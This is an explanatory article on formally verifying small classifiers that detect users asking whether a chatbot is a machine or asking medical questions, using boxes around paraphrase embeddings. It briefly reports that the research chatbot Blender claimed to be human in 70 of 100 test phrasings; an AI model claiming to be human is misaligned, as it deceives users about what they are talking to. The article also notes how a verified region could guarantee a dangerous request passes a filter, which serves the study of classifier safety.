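# Verifying chatbot disclosure and medical-query classifiers over regions of paraphrases

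## How a text classifier is verified over a region of paraphrases

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam. Developers normally test one by running it on thousands of labelled sentences and counting the mistakes. This measures its accuracy on those sentences but doesn't guarantee that it will classify the next one a user types correctly. Formal verification of a neural network is an attempt to prove mathematically that the network gives the right output for every input in an infinite set. Most work in the field has dealt with images, where the inputs are already numbers.

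Between 2022 and 2025, Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues tried to get proofs of this kind for language. They worked on two classifiers that could screen what users type to a chatbot. The disclosure classifier detects users asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the group chose it because of new laws against chatbots that mislead people about what they are. The medical-query classifier detects requests for medical information or advice, which a chatbot's owner may not want it to answer. Both kinds of request can be worded in many ways. For example, "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" call for the same disclosure. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) argue in *NLP verification* that a system would in theory have to recognise every such question to comply with the law.

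### The encoder, the classifier and the proved statement

The systems in these studies have two parts, an encoder E and a classifier N. The encoder is a ready-made language model that turns a sentence s into a fixed-length list of numbers E(s), called its embedding. The smallest encoder in the studies outputs 384 numbers, so its embeddings are points in a 384-dimensional space. Developers train encoders to give sentences with similar meanings nearby embeddings. The classifier is a much smaller network that takes the embedding and outputs one score for each label, positive or negative. The positive label means a question about the chatbot's identity in one case and a medical query in the other. The system computes N(E(s)) and chooses the label with the higher score.

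The verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network gives the same label throughout a region, examines only N because language models are too large. In *ANTONIO*, a paper on the software library that automates the whole procedure, Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) note that the basic version of the language model BERT has about 110 million parameters and GPT-3 about 175 billion, far more than verifiers could handle. Two years later the group put the limit at tens of millions of parameters. Depth is also a problem. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that a verifier's approximations accumulate from layer to layer until the result is too imprecise to use. The classifiers in the 2025 experiments are much smaller. One takes 30 numbers as input, passes them through 128 hidden units and outputs two scores, using roughly 4,200 parameters.

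For a region S of the embedding space, the verifier tries to establish this:

for every point x in S, N(x) = positive.

S contains infinitely many points, so no amount of testing could settle the matter. But the statement a chatbot's owner would like to have is a different one:

for every sentence s that asks whether the speaker is a machine, N(E(s)) = positive.

The first statement would imply the second only if the embedding of every such question fell inside some verified region, which the proof does not establish. The proved statement does not involve E or the meaning of any sentence. It implies that any sentence whose embedding lies in S will get the positive label, whatever the sentence means.

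### Boxes around a sentence and its variants

Someone has to choose S. To verify an image classifier, researchers usually take a picture and let every pixel value move up or down by up to a small amount ε, which gives a cube around the picture. Every point in that cube is also a picture. But a point in a cube around a sentence's embedding need not correspond to any sentence, and a cube small enough for a verifier to handle may contain no sentence except the one at its centre.

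Casadio and colleagues therefore let language determine the shape. They take a sentence and produce variants of it, altered versions that should keep the meaning: typing errors, dropped or repeated words, or full rephrasings. From "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" they get, among others, a version with "can" doubled and one that ends in "chatbot a". They embed the original and its variants and draw a box around the resulting points. If the embeddings are v₀, v₁, …, v_b, the lower limit of the box in dimension j is the smallest j-th coordinate among them and the upper limit is the largest:

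a_j = min(v₀ⱼ, …, v_bⱼ) and c_j = max(v₀ⱼ, …, v_bⱼ).

A point x belongs to the box when a_j ≤ x_j ≤ c_j in every dimension j. An original sentence and its six variants give seven points and one box, so a data set with thousands of positive sentences gives thousands of boxes.

A box fits a set of points loosely. The tightest convex shape around the points is their convex hull, which in two dimensions is the outline a rubber band would take if stretched around them. However, the number of steps needed to compute a hull around p points in m dimensions grows as p to the power m/2. In the group's first study, *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022), p was 1,904 and m was 384, so the number of steps has about 630 digits. The group also tried a faster method that approximates the hull from inside, but the resulting shape was so small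 that it contained hardly any sentences. Zonotopes, which are something like boxes with slanted sides, fit better than boxes and take a manageable amount of computation, but the most precise verifiers do not support them. Every verifier supports boxes, and building one only requires finding the minimum and maximum in each dimension.

The group recovers some of the lost precision by rotating the data before drawing the box. If the points form a long diagonal streak, a box with sides parallel to the axes is mostly empty. After the streak is rotated to run along an axis, a much narrower box can contain it.

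### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings had only two coordinates, x and y, and that a question and two variants of it were at (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9). x ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 and y from 0.5 to 0.9, so the box around these points is [0.2, 0.4] by [0.5, 0.9].

The first example is a classifier that answers "positive" whenever x + y is above 0.6. The lowest value of x + y in the box is 0.7, at the corner (0.2, 0.5), so the classifier answers "positive" at every point of the box. Checking one corner is enough for any rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, in any number of dimensions. The sum is lowest at the corner where each variable with a positive weight is at its lower limit and each variable with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Kezins and colleagues use this same calculation on the last layer of classifiers that detect toxic text.

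Now suppose that an unrelated sentence, such as a remark about the weather, has its embedding at (0.35, 0.7), which is inside the box. The classifier will provably classify the remark as a question about the chatbot's identity. The proof is still correct, because it covers every point in the box, regardless of which sentence is embedded there.

A second classifier answers "positive" whenever y − x is above 0.15. It classifies all three sentences correctly, since their values of y − x are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. Verification still fails, because y − x is only 0.1 at the corner (0.4, 0.5), where no sentence lies.

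Replacing the box with a tighter shape, the convex hull of the three points, would help with one of these problems but not the other. The hull is a triangle that fills less than half of the box and leaves out the irrelevant corner (0.4, 0.5). The lowest value of y − x over the triangle is 0.2, so the second rule would pass. But the triangle still contains the weather remark, because the encoder placed it at (0.35, 0.7).

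### Complete and incomplete verifiers

With a real classifier, checking one corner of the region is not enough, because the hidden units make its function nonlinear. The usual unit, a ReLU, passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. A verifier has to handle 128 of these units at once. It looks for a counterexample, a point in the region that gets the wrong label, and proves the property by showing that none exists. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the field's yearly contest gives ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, zero for "unknown" or running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

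Incomplete verifiers start from the limits of the box and compute, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's output. If the ranges of the final scores allow only the positive label, the proof is complete. But the computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose that, over the box from the example, one hidden unit computes x + y and another computes x. Their ranges are 0.7 to 1.3 and 0.2 to 0.4. If the next layer subtracts the second from the first, a verifier that tracks only ranges computes a result between 0.3 and 1.1. The actual result is y, which is never below 0.5. If the label depends on the result being above 0.4, this verifier will answer "unknown" even though the condition always holds. ERAN, the incomplete verifier in the Casadio studies, also tracks linear relations between units and so avoids this error, but it still has to approximate wherever a ReLU's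 input can be positive at some points of the region and negative at others.

A complete verifier removes the approximation by splitting cases. For each undecided ReLU, it considers the parts of the region where the input is positive and negative separately. The ReLU is linear within each part, and once every ReLU is linear, linear programming gives an exact answer. Marabou, which the group used alongside ERAN, works roughly this way. The number of cases can double with every undecided ReLU, so modern tools such as α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 contest, compute bounds first and split only where the bounds don't settle the answer. "Complete" means that the tool will reach a definite yes or no given enough time, though in practice it may hit a time limit first.

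Both kinds of verifier are sound, meaning that any proof they report is valid. They differ in what a failure means. When ERAN fails to verify a region, the classifier may be wrong somewhere in it, or the bounds may have been too loose. The percentage of verified regions alone doesn't show which.

### Robust training inside the box

Ordinary training fits a classifier to the embeddings of actual sentences but does not constrain its output in the empty parts of a box. The second rule in the example had this defect. Robust training searches those parts for points the classifier gets wrong and trains on them.

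The search method is projected gradient descent. It starts at a point x(0) in the box and computes the loss L, a number that measures how badly the classifier's output at that point misses the correct label. It then moves the point in the direction that makes the loss larger, and repeats:

x(t+1) = proj_S [ x(t) + γ · sign(∇L(x(t), label)) ].

Here ∇L is the gradient, which shows whether increasing each coordinate would raise or lower the loss; γ is the step size; and proj_S moves the point back into the region if a step leaves it. The usual version of the method searches a cube and takes steps of equal size in every dimension. A box can be a hundred times wider in one dimension than in another, so Casadio and colleagues make the step in each dimension proportional to the box's width there.

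In the two-dimensional example, with the rule that y − x must exceed 0.15, the loss grows as x rises and y falls. Let each step be a quarter of the box's width in each dimension, so 0.05 in x and 0.1 in y. From the sentence at (0.3, 0.9), the search moves to (0.35, 0.8) and then to (0.4, 0.7). The next step would take x to 0.45, outside the box, so the projection returns x to 0.4, giving (0.4, 0.6). One more step reaches the corner (0.4, 0.5), where the rule fails. Training then adjusts the classifier to label this point correctly, perhaps by lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.05. The verifier can then prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. However, the classifier now also labels points far from the box as positive, such as (0.6, 0.7), where a sentence of the other class might lie.

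In a real network the search may miss the worst point, so the verifier is still needed after robust training. The training makes the verifier's proof more likely to succeed.

### Three percentages

The first measure that the group reports, verifiability, is standard in the field. Given regions S₁, …, S_l, each with the label it ought to get, let V(Sᵢ) be 1 if the verifier proves that N gives that label throughout Sᵢ, and 0 if it does not. Then

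verifiability = (V(S₁) + … + V(S_l)) / l.

This figure is easy to inflate. Any part of a verified region also satisfies the property, so shrinking the regions can only make the task easier, and in the limit each region shrinks to the single point it started from. Verifiability may then reach 100% with no unseen sentence inside any region. Casadio and colleagues therefore added a second measure, generalisability. Let T be a set of embeddings of sentence variants that ought to get the positive label. Then

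generalisability = |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |T|,

the share of those embeddings that fall inside at least one region. Neither the classifier nor the verifier enters into it, only the encoder, the regions and the choice of T. Larger regions tend to raise generalisability and lower verifiability, and much of the experimental work went into easing that conflict.

The third measure, embedding error, deals with intruders like the weather remark. Let W be a set of embeddings of sentences that belong to the other class. Then

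embedding error = (number of regions Sᵢ that contain at least one element of W) / l.

The embedding error counts regions, whereas generalisability counts sentences, so a region with fifty intruders adds no more to the embedding error than a region with one. Because W is a finite list, an error of zero means that none of the listed sentences fell into a region, but sentences outside the list still might.

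The two-dimensional example has one region. Verifiability is 100% for the rule on x + y and 0% for the original rule on y − x. If one of four new paraphrases falls in the box, generalisability is 25%. The weather remark makes the embedding error 100%.

### The embedding gap

The mismatch between a geometric region and the sentences it should represent is called the embedding gap, a term Casadio and colleagues use in two senses.

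Sentences are discrete and the embedding space is continuous, so most points (in the mathematical sense) in the space, and in a verified region, are not the embedding of any sentence. There is also no way to run the encoder backwards to list the sentences that a region contains. Kezins and colleagues had the same problem with points that were given the wrong label. Their method showed that such points existed, but they could not turn them into text that anyone might type.

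An encoder may place sentences with different meanings close together, so a region drawn around one sentence can include others that mean something else. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about anybody's identity. If its embedding falls into the verified region, the classifier is still guaranteed to treat it as a question about identity. With a disclosure classifier, this is a nuisance because the chatbot would needlessly announce that it is a machine. If the verified region were instead meant for supposedly harmless requests, the classifier would be guaranteed to let through any dangerous request inside it.

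Other fields that verify neural networks have a milder form of this problem. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) define the embedding gap more broadly, as the lack of a practical method for connecting a proof about a network to a statement about the things its inputs represent. Their example is a network that steers a car to keep it on the road in a cross-wind. The network receives the car's position in metres, rescaled by the formula (x + 4)/8. The condition "within 3.25 metres of the centre" becomes an interval from about 0.09 to 0.91, which is easy to convert back to metres. Their software, also named Vehicle, automates such translations. Sentences present a more basic obstacle than the size of the encoder. Nobody can write "asks whether the speaker is a machine" as a formula, so there is no exact statement of what the sentences mean for the proof to connect to.

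Negation is a convenient test of how often encoders confuse meanings, because one small word reverses a sentence. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared encoders by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. With one encoder, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a similarity of 0.82 to a close paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation. In a larger set, when people had rated two sentences roughly equivalent, the first was closer to its negation than to the second in 51.57% of cases on average. The encoders did better on pairs rated nearly identical in meaning, where the paraphrase was closer in 77.25% of cases. *Sentence Smith* (2025), which tests embedding models with deliberately altered sentences, reports that negation confused a model in 29.17% of cases.

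These distances are between pairs of embeddings, and two embeddings can be close without being in the same box. Whether confusing two sentences does any harm also depends on whether they should get the same label. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity, and Casadio and colleagues count it as a legitimate variant. They left negation out for medical queries because "no pain when straightening knee" may not be a request for help.

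## The 2022 attempt to verify one region around every "Are you a robot?" question

In their 2022 study, Casadio and colleagues said that laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves if asked had inspired the disclosure classifier. They cited California's 2018 bot law and the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal. Neither law makes the basic duty to disclose depend on being asked, and most later laws don't either.

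### When the law requires a chatbot to disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive that person in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law has applied since July 2019, and the digest of a newer California act on customer service chatbots, *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026), still lists it as existing law. Because the offence requires an intent to mislead, a chatbot that failed to recognise "r u a bot" would probably not break the law, but one used with that intent could break it even if nobody asked whether it was a bot.

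In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the first interaction begins, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's guidelines on the article (2026) expect one prominent notice before the first interaction to be enough in most cases. They also interpret the article as requiring providers to ensure disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature, or when the conversation suggests that the person is probably confused about it. This interpretation has a weaker status than the article itself, and according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines become applicable only on formal adoption, after translation into all the official languages.

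Utah's law best fits the classifier. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the customer asks in "a clear and unambiguous request". (Licensed professionals have a separate duty to disclose some high-risk uses without being asked.) But the same chapter protects a business from enforcement if its chatbot discloses what it is at the outset and throughout the conversation, so a business can comply without recognising the question.

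Other American states regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires a notice at the start and at least every three hours, and reasonable measures to stop the chatbot claiming to be human, "including when asked". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York also requires notices at the start and every three hours, as MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026) reports, while Maine requires one for any chatbot used in trade that a reasonable consumer would take for a person. As of December 2026, Utah's consumer rule is the only one of these in which the question itself triggers the duty. In the other states, a classifier that recognises the question would mostly back up a notice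 the user should already have seen.

### The R-U-A-Robot dataset

To train such a classifier, Casadio and colleagues used *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021), a collection of 6,800 English sentences. Gros and colleagues had assembled it because the chatbots of the time handled the question badly. In January 2021 they asked several systems the question in 100 different phrasings. Amazon's Alexa confirmed 15 times that it was not human, and Google Assistant did so 35 times. Blender, a research chatbot trained on conversations between people, claimed 70 times to be human. Some of the phrasings were rare, so these figures don't show how often real users got a wrong answer.

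A sentence in the dataset is positive if "I am a chatbot" would clearly be an appropriate reply, negative if that reply would be inappropriate or make no sense, and ambiguous if the case is unclear. The dataset has 2,720 positive, 680 ambiguous and 3,400 negative sentences.

All the positive sentences come from a grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from interchangeable parts. In a simplified version, two openings ("are you a" and "am i talking to a") combine with six nouns, such as "robot" and "real person", to give 12 questions. The real grammar has more than 150 rules for positive sentences and can produce over 100,000 of them. After the first few thousand, most new ones are small edits or misspellings of earlier ones. Gros and colleagues wrote the first version themselves, then surveyed 34 people, mostly paid crowdworkers, and used about 390 of the resulting sentences to extend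 it. The task confused many respondents, and about 40% of their sentences did not fit the requested label.

Gros and colleagues made the negative sentences hard to classify by searching existing collections of conversations for sentences that share words with the positive ones. They took 1,360 of these, including "yes, I am a people person. Do you?", and added 680 random sentences from the same collections. If all the negative sentences were random, a classifier could score well by looking for the word "robot" or the phrase "are you a", but would fail on "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?".

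Many labels were debatable, and one person did most of the label review. The labelling guide covers over 35 categories of sentence. "Are you a nice person?" is positive, but "are you a nice robot?" is ambiguous because the user may already know it is a robot and be asking whether it is nice. "If you are human, tell me your shoe size" is also ambiguous. "Are you a mother?" and "do you have feelings?" are negative because "I am a chatbot" would not be a sufficient answer.

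Gros and colleagues trained several classifiers on 4,760 of the sentences and kept 1,020 for the final test. BERT, the best of the classifiers that learned from the data, chose the right one of three labels for 95.5% of the test sentences and got about 46 wrong. Some of these were edge cases like the ones above, and others were plain questions in unusual wording, such as "r u an machine".

A second test is more worrying for anyone who wants to draw regions around these sentences. Gros and colleagues asked 31 more crowdworkers for new sentences, encouraging them to be creative, and collected 370. BERT's accuracy fell to 89.5%. They also took the grammar that generated every positive sentence in the dataset and used it as a classifier, which labels a sentence positive if the rules can produce it. It recognised only 47.6% of the new positive sentences.

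### Merging the ambiguous sentences with the positive ones

Casadio and colleagues reduced the three labels to two by training their classifier to label ambiguous sentences as positive. They reasoned that a chatbot should identify itself even when nobody has explicitly asked. Merging the labels also gave each class 2,380 training sentences.

The merger removes some disputes about labels, because the nice person and the nice robot now get the same label. It also fits the European guidelines, which cover users who merely seem confused, better than it fits Utah's rule about unambiguous requests. But the line between ambiguous and negative remains, with "are you a mother?" on the negative side, and a sentence with a disputable label can later seem not to belong in a region that contains it.

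### Boxes around the whole class

In the 2022 study, Casadio and colleagues looked for one region, or a few, that would contain every positive sentence and no negative ones. They did not yet give each question its own box. The 384-dimensional embeddings from their main encoder, a small Sentence-BERT model, looked promising. A linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, got over 97% of the sentences in each class right. One fitted only to the training sentences still got about 93% of the test sentences right.

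They turned to boxes after failing to compute a usable convex hull. The first was the smallest box containing all 1,904 positive training sentences, ignoring the ambiguous ones. It also contained 37 of the 510 negative test sentences, which made it useless for verification, because a classifier that labels any of those 37 correctly cannot label the whole box positive.

They tried two remedies. The first shrank the box until it contained no negative sentences, while keeping as many positive ones as possible. The second divided the positive sentences into clusters of nearby points and drew a box around each cluster, increasing the number of clusters until no box contained a negative sentence. They applied both remedies with and without first rotating the data. The table gives the number of sentences inside the boxes in each case, calculated from the percentages in the study.

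| Region | Positive training sentences (of 1,904) | Positive test sentences (of 408) | Ambiguous test sentences (of 102) | Negative test sentences (of 510) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,904 (100%) | 303 (74.3%) | 29 | 37 |
| One box, rotated | 1,904 (100%) | 224 (54.9%) | 2 | 4 |
| Shrunken box | 156 (8.2%) | 21 (5.1%) | 2 | 0 |
| Shrunken box, rotated | 1,517 (79.7%) | 161 (39.5%) | 2 | 0 |
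| 29 cluster boxes | 1,904 (100%) | 62 (15.2%) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 cluster boxes, rotated | 1,904 (100%) | 149 (36.5%) | 1 | 0 |

Without rotation, the box had to lose more than nine tenths of its positive training sentences to exclude every negative one. Rotation reduced that loss to about a fifth and cut the number of clusters needed from 29 to 4.

The column for positive test sentences shows how many new questions a successful proof could have covered. The 29 cluster boxes contain every sentence used to build them but only 62 of the 408 new ones. The best region without negative sentences, the rotated and shrunken box, contains 161. Proving the label throughout that box would therefore have covered about four in ten unseen questions, and these came from the same grammar as the training questions. The box might have contained a smaller share of the crowdworkers' freer sentences, but the study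 did not test them.

### No box verified in 384 dimensions

The classifier had two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 units, and about 132,000 parameters. It labelled 95–96% of the test sentences correctly, including every positive sentence inside the boxes. BERT did about as well on a harder task, choosing between three labels instead of two.

Casadio and colleagues then ran the verifier ERAN on 35 combinations of boxes and training methods. They tried two other encoders, added hidden layers and trained for longer. They divided the positive class into as many as 500 clusters, which left an average of fewer than four sentences per box. ERAN verified none of the boxes.

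They also tried two ways of training the classifier on the space between the sentences. The first was to add up to 100,000 random points for each label, with points inside the boxes labelled positive and points in the surrounding space labelled negative. Verification still failed, but accuracy on the test sentences fell by only about one percentage point, which they took as further evidence that the boxes enclosed the classes correctly.

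That conclusion doesn't follow. Most of the positive test sentences lie outside the shrunken and clustered boxes, in the space from which the negative points came. A classifier that had learned to call the inside of the rotated, shrunken box positive and the outside negative would have correctly classified 163 of the 510 positive and ambiguous test sentences and all 510 negative ones, for an accuracy of 66%. Since the actual accuracy hardly changed, the classifier must have learned some other boundary despite the 200,000 extra points.

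The second method was robust training that searched for wrongly labelled points from random starting places in the boxes. It didn't lead to a verified box either.

### Three explanations for the failure

ERAN has a complete and an incomplete mode. Casadio and colleagues don't specify which they used, but they suspected that its approximations contributed to the failure, which suggests they used the incomplete one. In that mode, verification can fail because the classifier mislabels some point in the box or because ERAN's bounds are too loose, and they did not determine which happened. They suggest three explanations, the first being that the boxes were too big.

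For comparison, they put a cube around each positive test sentence and looked for the largest one that ERAN could verify. It had a radius of 0.001, so every coordinate could move up or down by that much. They give the volume of their boxes as about 10⁻³¹⁹ and that of the cubes as about 10⁻¹¹⁴⁹. The second number seems to be a mistake, because a cube with sides of 0.002 in 384 dimensions has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰³⁶. The boxes are still larger by more than 700 orders of magnitude.

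The difference of 700 orders of magnitude in volume overstates the gap, because differences in width multiply across 384 dimensions. A cube with the same volume as the boxes would have sides of about 0.15, some 70 times the width of the cubes that ERAN could verify. That is still a big gap, but it is easier to imagine closing than the difference in volume suggests.

The linear classifier helps to explain why a wide box is so much harder than the test sentences inside it. As in the two-dimensional example, the lowest score of a linear rule lies at a corner of the box. Suppose the rule gives all m dimensions equal weight and the box is equally wide in each. At a random point, some coordinates raise the score and others lower it, so they largely cancel out, and the score typically differs from the score at the centre by about √(m/3) times the most that one coordinate can change it. At the worst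 corner, every coordinate lowers the score by that maximum, so the difference is m times the maximum. The score at the corner is therefore √(3m) times as far from the central score as the score at a typical random point, or about 34 times as far in 384 dimensions.

The real classifier is not linear, and real embeddings do not vary independently in every dimension. Still, this suggests why the random points helped so little with verification. Even 100,000 of them would be very unlikely to include one near the worst corner, but a verifier has to account for that corner.

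### Cubes too small to hold a second sentence

The second explanation concerns the distance between sentences. If ERAN can verify small cubes, one could give up on large boxes and put a cube around every sentence, as in work on images. Casadio and colleagues looked at whether such cubes would contain any other sentences. On a standard set of clothing images, verifiers can handle a radius of about 0.1, a hundred times what ERAN managed here, but the two radii are hard to compare because pixel values and embedding coordinates have different scales. The distance between sentences is a better comparison, and the closest two embeddings in this dataset are 0.05 apart.

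The study doesn't specify how it measured that distance, but no cube around one sentence in the dataset reaches another sentence, even though the dataset is full of near-duplicates that differ by a typing error. If 0.05 is the largest difference in any one coordinate, it is 50 times the radius of the cube. If it is the straight-line distance, it is more than twice the distance from the cube's centre to its corners, which is 0.001 × √384, or about 0.02.

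A verified cube therefore covers infinitely many points but only one known sentence. For the dataset, running the classifier once on that sentence would have shown as much. An unlisted variant might fall inside a cube, but Casadio and colleagues thought this unlikely and concluded that cubes of this size had no practical use.

### Two boxes in 30 dimensions

The third explanation is that ERAN's approximations work badly with as many as 384 inputs. To test this, Casadio and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to 30 numbers, one for each of the 30 directions in which the embeddings varied most.

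This time ERAN verified two boxes, but only when the classifier had gone through robust training. One box held six positive sentences that were near-copies of one another. The other held three: "who am i chatting with?", the same question with "with" misspelled as "iwth", and the same question without its question mark.

The result fits the third explanation but doesn't rule out the other two. With 30 inputs, ERAN has less to approximate, but the worst corner is also less extreme, at about 9.5 times the typical deviation instead of 34, so the classifier is less likely to be wrong there. The two boxes were also tiny compared with the class-wide ones. The need for robust training suggests the classifier was part of the problem, although such training can also make a classifier easier for ERAN to approximate. A complete search might have distinguished between these explanations by finding a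 counterexample in one of the failed boxes, but the study reports none.

Reducing the dimensions also changes what the proof covers, because a box in 30 dimensions places no limit on the 354 discarded directions. Any sentence that matches the question in the 30 remaining dimensions gets the positive label, however much its full embedding differs. If one of the discarded directions helped distinguish questions about the chatbot from other questions, the classifier can no longer use it.

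Casadio and colleagues called the result a small success against changes to individual characters. It covers nine sentences, while the dataset has 2,720 positive ones, and a spelling corrector could probably have handled much of the variation among the nine. They left open, among other questions, whether a verifier could handle a box containing sentences that differ by more than a typing error.

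## The disclosure classifier with a separate region for each question

After failing to verify boxes around the whole class, Casadio and colleagues drew a small box around each question and its variants. They published the first results in 2023 with their software library, ANTONIO. Their 2025 study repeats those results and also measures how many other variants fall inside the boxes.

### How ANTONIO prepares a verification problem

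The ANTONIO library makes variants of a set of labelled sentences. It embeds them with a small Sentence-BERT encoder, rotates the data and uses principal component analysis to shorten each embedding, from 384 numbers to 30 in these experiments. It draws the boxes, trains the classifiers and writes both to the file formats of the yearly verification contest, so any verifier that competes there can read them. Casadio and colleagues connected it to ERAN and Marabou. The contest still uses a benchmark made by this method, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

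A user can replace any one stage without changing the others. For example, they can verify the same classifier on differently shaped boxes, or differently trained classifiers on the same boxes, to find out what caused a better result.

Casadio and colleagues trained the small classifier, which has 30 inputs and 128 hidden units, five times. On average, it labelled 93.57% of the disclosure test sentences correctly, about two percentage points less than the larger 2022 classifier, which took all 384 numbers as input. A medical-query classifier of the same size as the small one reached 94.49%.

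### Typing errors and changed words

The variants in these experiments imitate careless typing. ANTONIO makes them by fixed rules, five for single characters and six for whole words.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| **Original question** | **Are you a robot?** |
| Insert a character | Are yovu a robot? |
| Delete a character | Are you a robt? |
| Replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard | Are you a ronot? |
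| Swap two characters | Are you a rboot? |
| Repeat a character | Arre you a robot? |
| **Original question** | **Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?** |
| Delete a word | Can u tell if you are a chatbot? |
| Repeat a word | Can can u tell me if you are a chatbot? |
| Negate the verb | Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot? |
| Switch the verb between singular and plural | Can u tell me if you is a chatbot? |
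| Change the word order | Can u tell me if you are chatbot a? |
| Change the tense | Can u tell me if you were a chatbot? |

The character rules apply only to words of three or more letters and never change the first or last letter. They also don't change capitalization, because the encoder is case-insensitive.

The group drew the word box for the second question around seven points, so each of the box's 60 limits (two per dimension) is a coordinate of one of those points.

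Seven points are too few to estimate the limits of a box in 30 dimensions well. If an eighth variant came from the same process as the first seven, its value in any one dimension would be equally likely to have any rank among the eight, so it would have a 6 in 8 chance of being neither the lowest nor the highest. If the dimensions were independent, the chance of staying within the limits in all 30 would be 0.75³⁰, or about one in 5,600. Real variants should fall inside the box more often, since variants of one question probably differ in similar directions. A variant can also fall into another question's box, which the group's measure of generalisability counts as a success. With so many near-copies in the dataset, this could happen often.

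### Small cubes and one large box

For comparison, the group first tried regions that ignore the variants. They put a cube around each positive sentence, letting every coordinate move up or down by 0.005 in one version and 0.05 in another. They also drew a single box around the whole positive class and shrank it until it contained no negative sentences.

They then made a set of variants to see how many fell inside each kind of region. They applied every type of change to each positive sentence four times, in random places, and report 144,500 variants of the disclosure questions. The medical set has 11,209 variants, including some reworded by the language model Polyjuice. They used ERAN to try to verify the regions for the ordinary classifier.

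| Region | Disclosure: regions verified | Disclosure: variants inside | Medical: regions verified | Medical: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One box around the class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

Casadio and colleagues call this the verifiability-generalisability trade-off. The small cubes are easy to verify but contain few variants. The disclosure cubes held 2,821 variants, about one per cube, and the 989 medical cubes held 10 in total. The class-wide boxes held far more, but ERAN could not verify either of them.

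The group wants generalisability to become a standard measure in the field, because verifiability alone would favour the small cubes. The table supports this and also casts doubt on earlier work that verified small cubes or balls around words or sentences without counting the sentences inside them.

As in the 2022 study, comparing the regions by volume exaggerates how much they differ in size. In 30 dimensions, a cube with a radius of 0.05 has sides of 0.1 and a volume of 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. A cube with a radius of 0.005 has sides of 0.01 and a volume of 10⁻⁶⁰.

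The thirtieth root of a box's volume is the side length of a cube with the same volume. For the class-wide disclosure box, which has a volume of 7.55 × 10⁻¹¹, that length is about 0.46. This is about 46 times the side length of the smallest cubes, although the volumes differ by a factor of nearly 10⁵⁰.

Dividing the class into clusters didn't resolve the conflict. The group drew boxes around 50, 100, 200 and 250 clusters of disclosure questions. The average box volume in each set equalled that of a hypercube with sides between 0.20 and 0.29. ERAN verified at most 1.33% of any set.

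### Word boxes and character boxes

Boxes around individual questions and their variants did better than either extreme. With the ordinary classifier, ERAN verified 1.80% of the word boxes and 0.87% of the character boxes. Marabou, the complete verifier, verified 11.69% and 4.88%, respectively.

The study reports 3,400 boxes, but its total volumes imply 2,890, the number of positive and ambiguous sentences outside the test set. If 2,890 is right, ERAN verified 52 word boxes and Marabou about 338. The classifier was right everywhere in the boxes that only Marabou verified, but ERAN's bounds were too loose to prove it. Loose bounds may therefore also have contributed to the 2022 failures, though the boxes were much larger then. Marabou also failed to verify most word boxes. Wherever it completed its search without a proof, the box contains at least one point that the classifier gets wrong.

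The word boxes contained 68,882 of the 144,500 variants (47.67%). This is almost as many as the class-wide box contained, even though the word boxes' combined volume is less than 10⁻¹⁶ of that box's volume.

Casadio and colleagues find the result encouraging because the total volume of the word boxes is only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of a box around all the training sentences. This is less surprising in terms of width. An average word box has the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.10, and the box around all the sentences has the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.72, so the first cube is about 14% as wide as the second.

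### Does the shape of the box matter?

The group compared the word boxes with the cubes of radius 0.05 to test whether the variants gave the boxes a better shape. The average volumes are close, at 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ for the word boxes and 10⁻³⁰ for the cubes. Marabou verified 11.69% of the word boxes and 1.79% of the cubes. The word boxes contained 47.67% of the variants, compared with 38.47% for the cubes. Casadio and colleagues conclude that boxes based on meaning are more precise than cubes of similar volume, and that this improves verifiability and generalisability.

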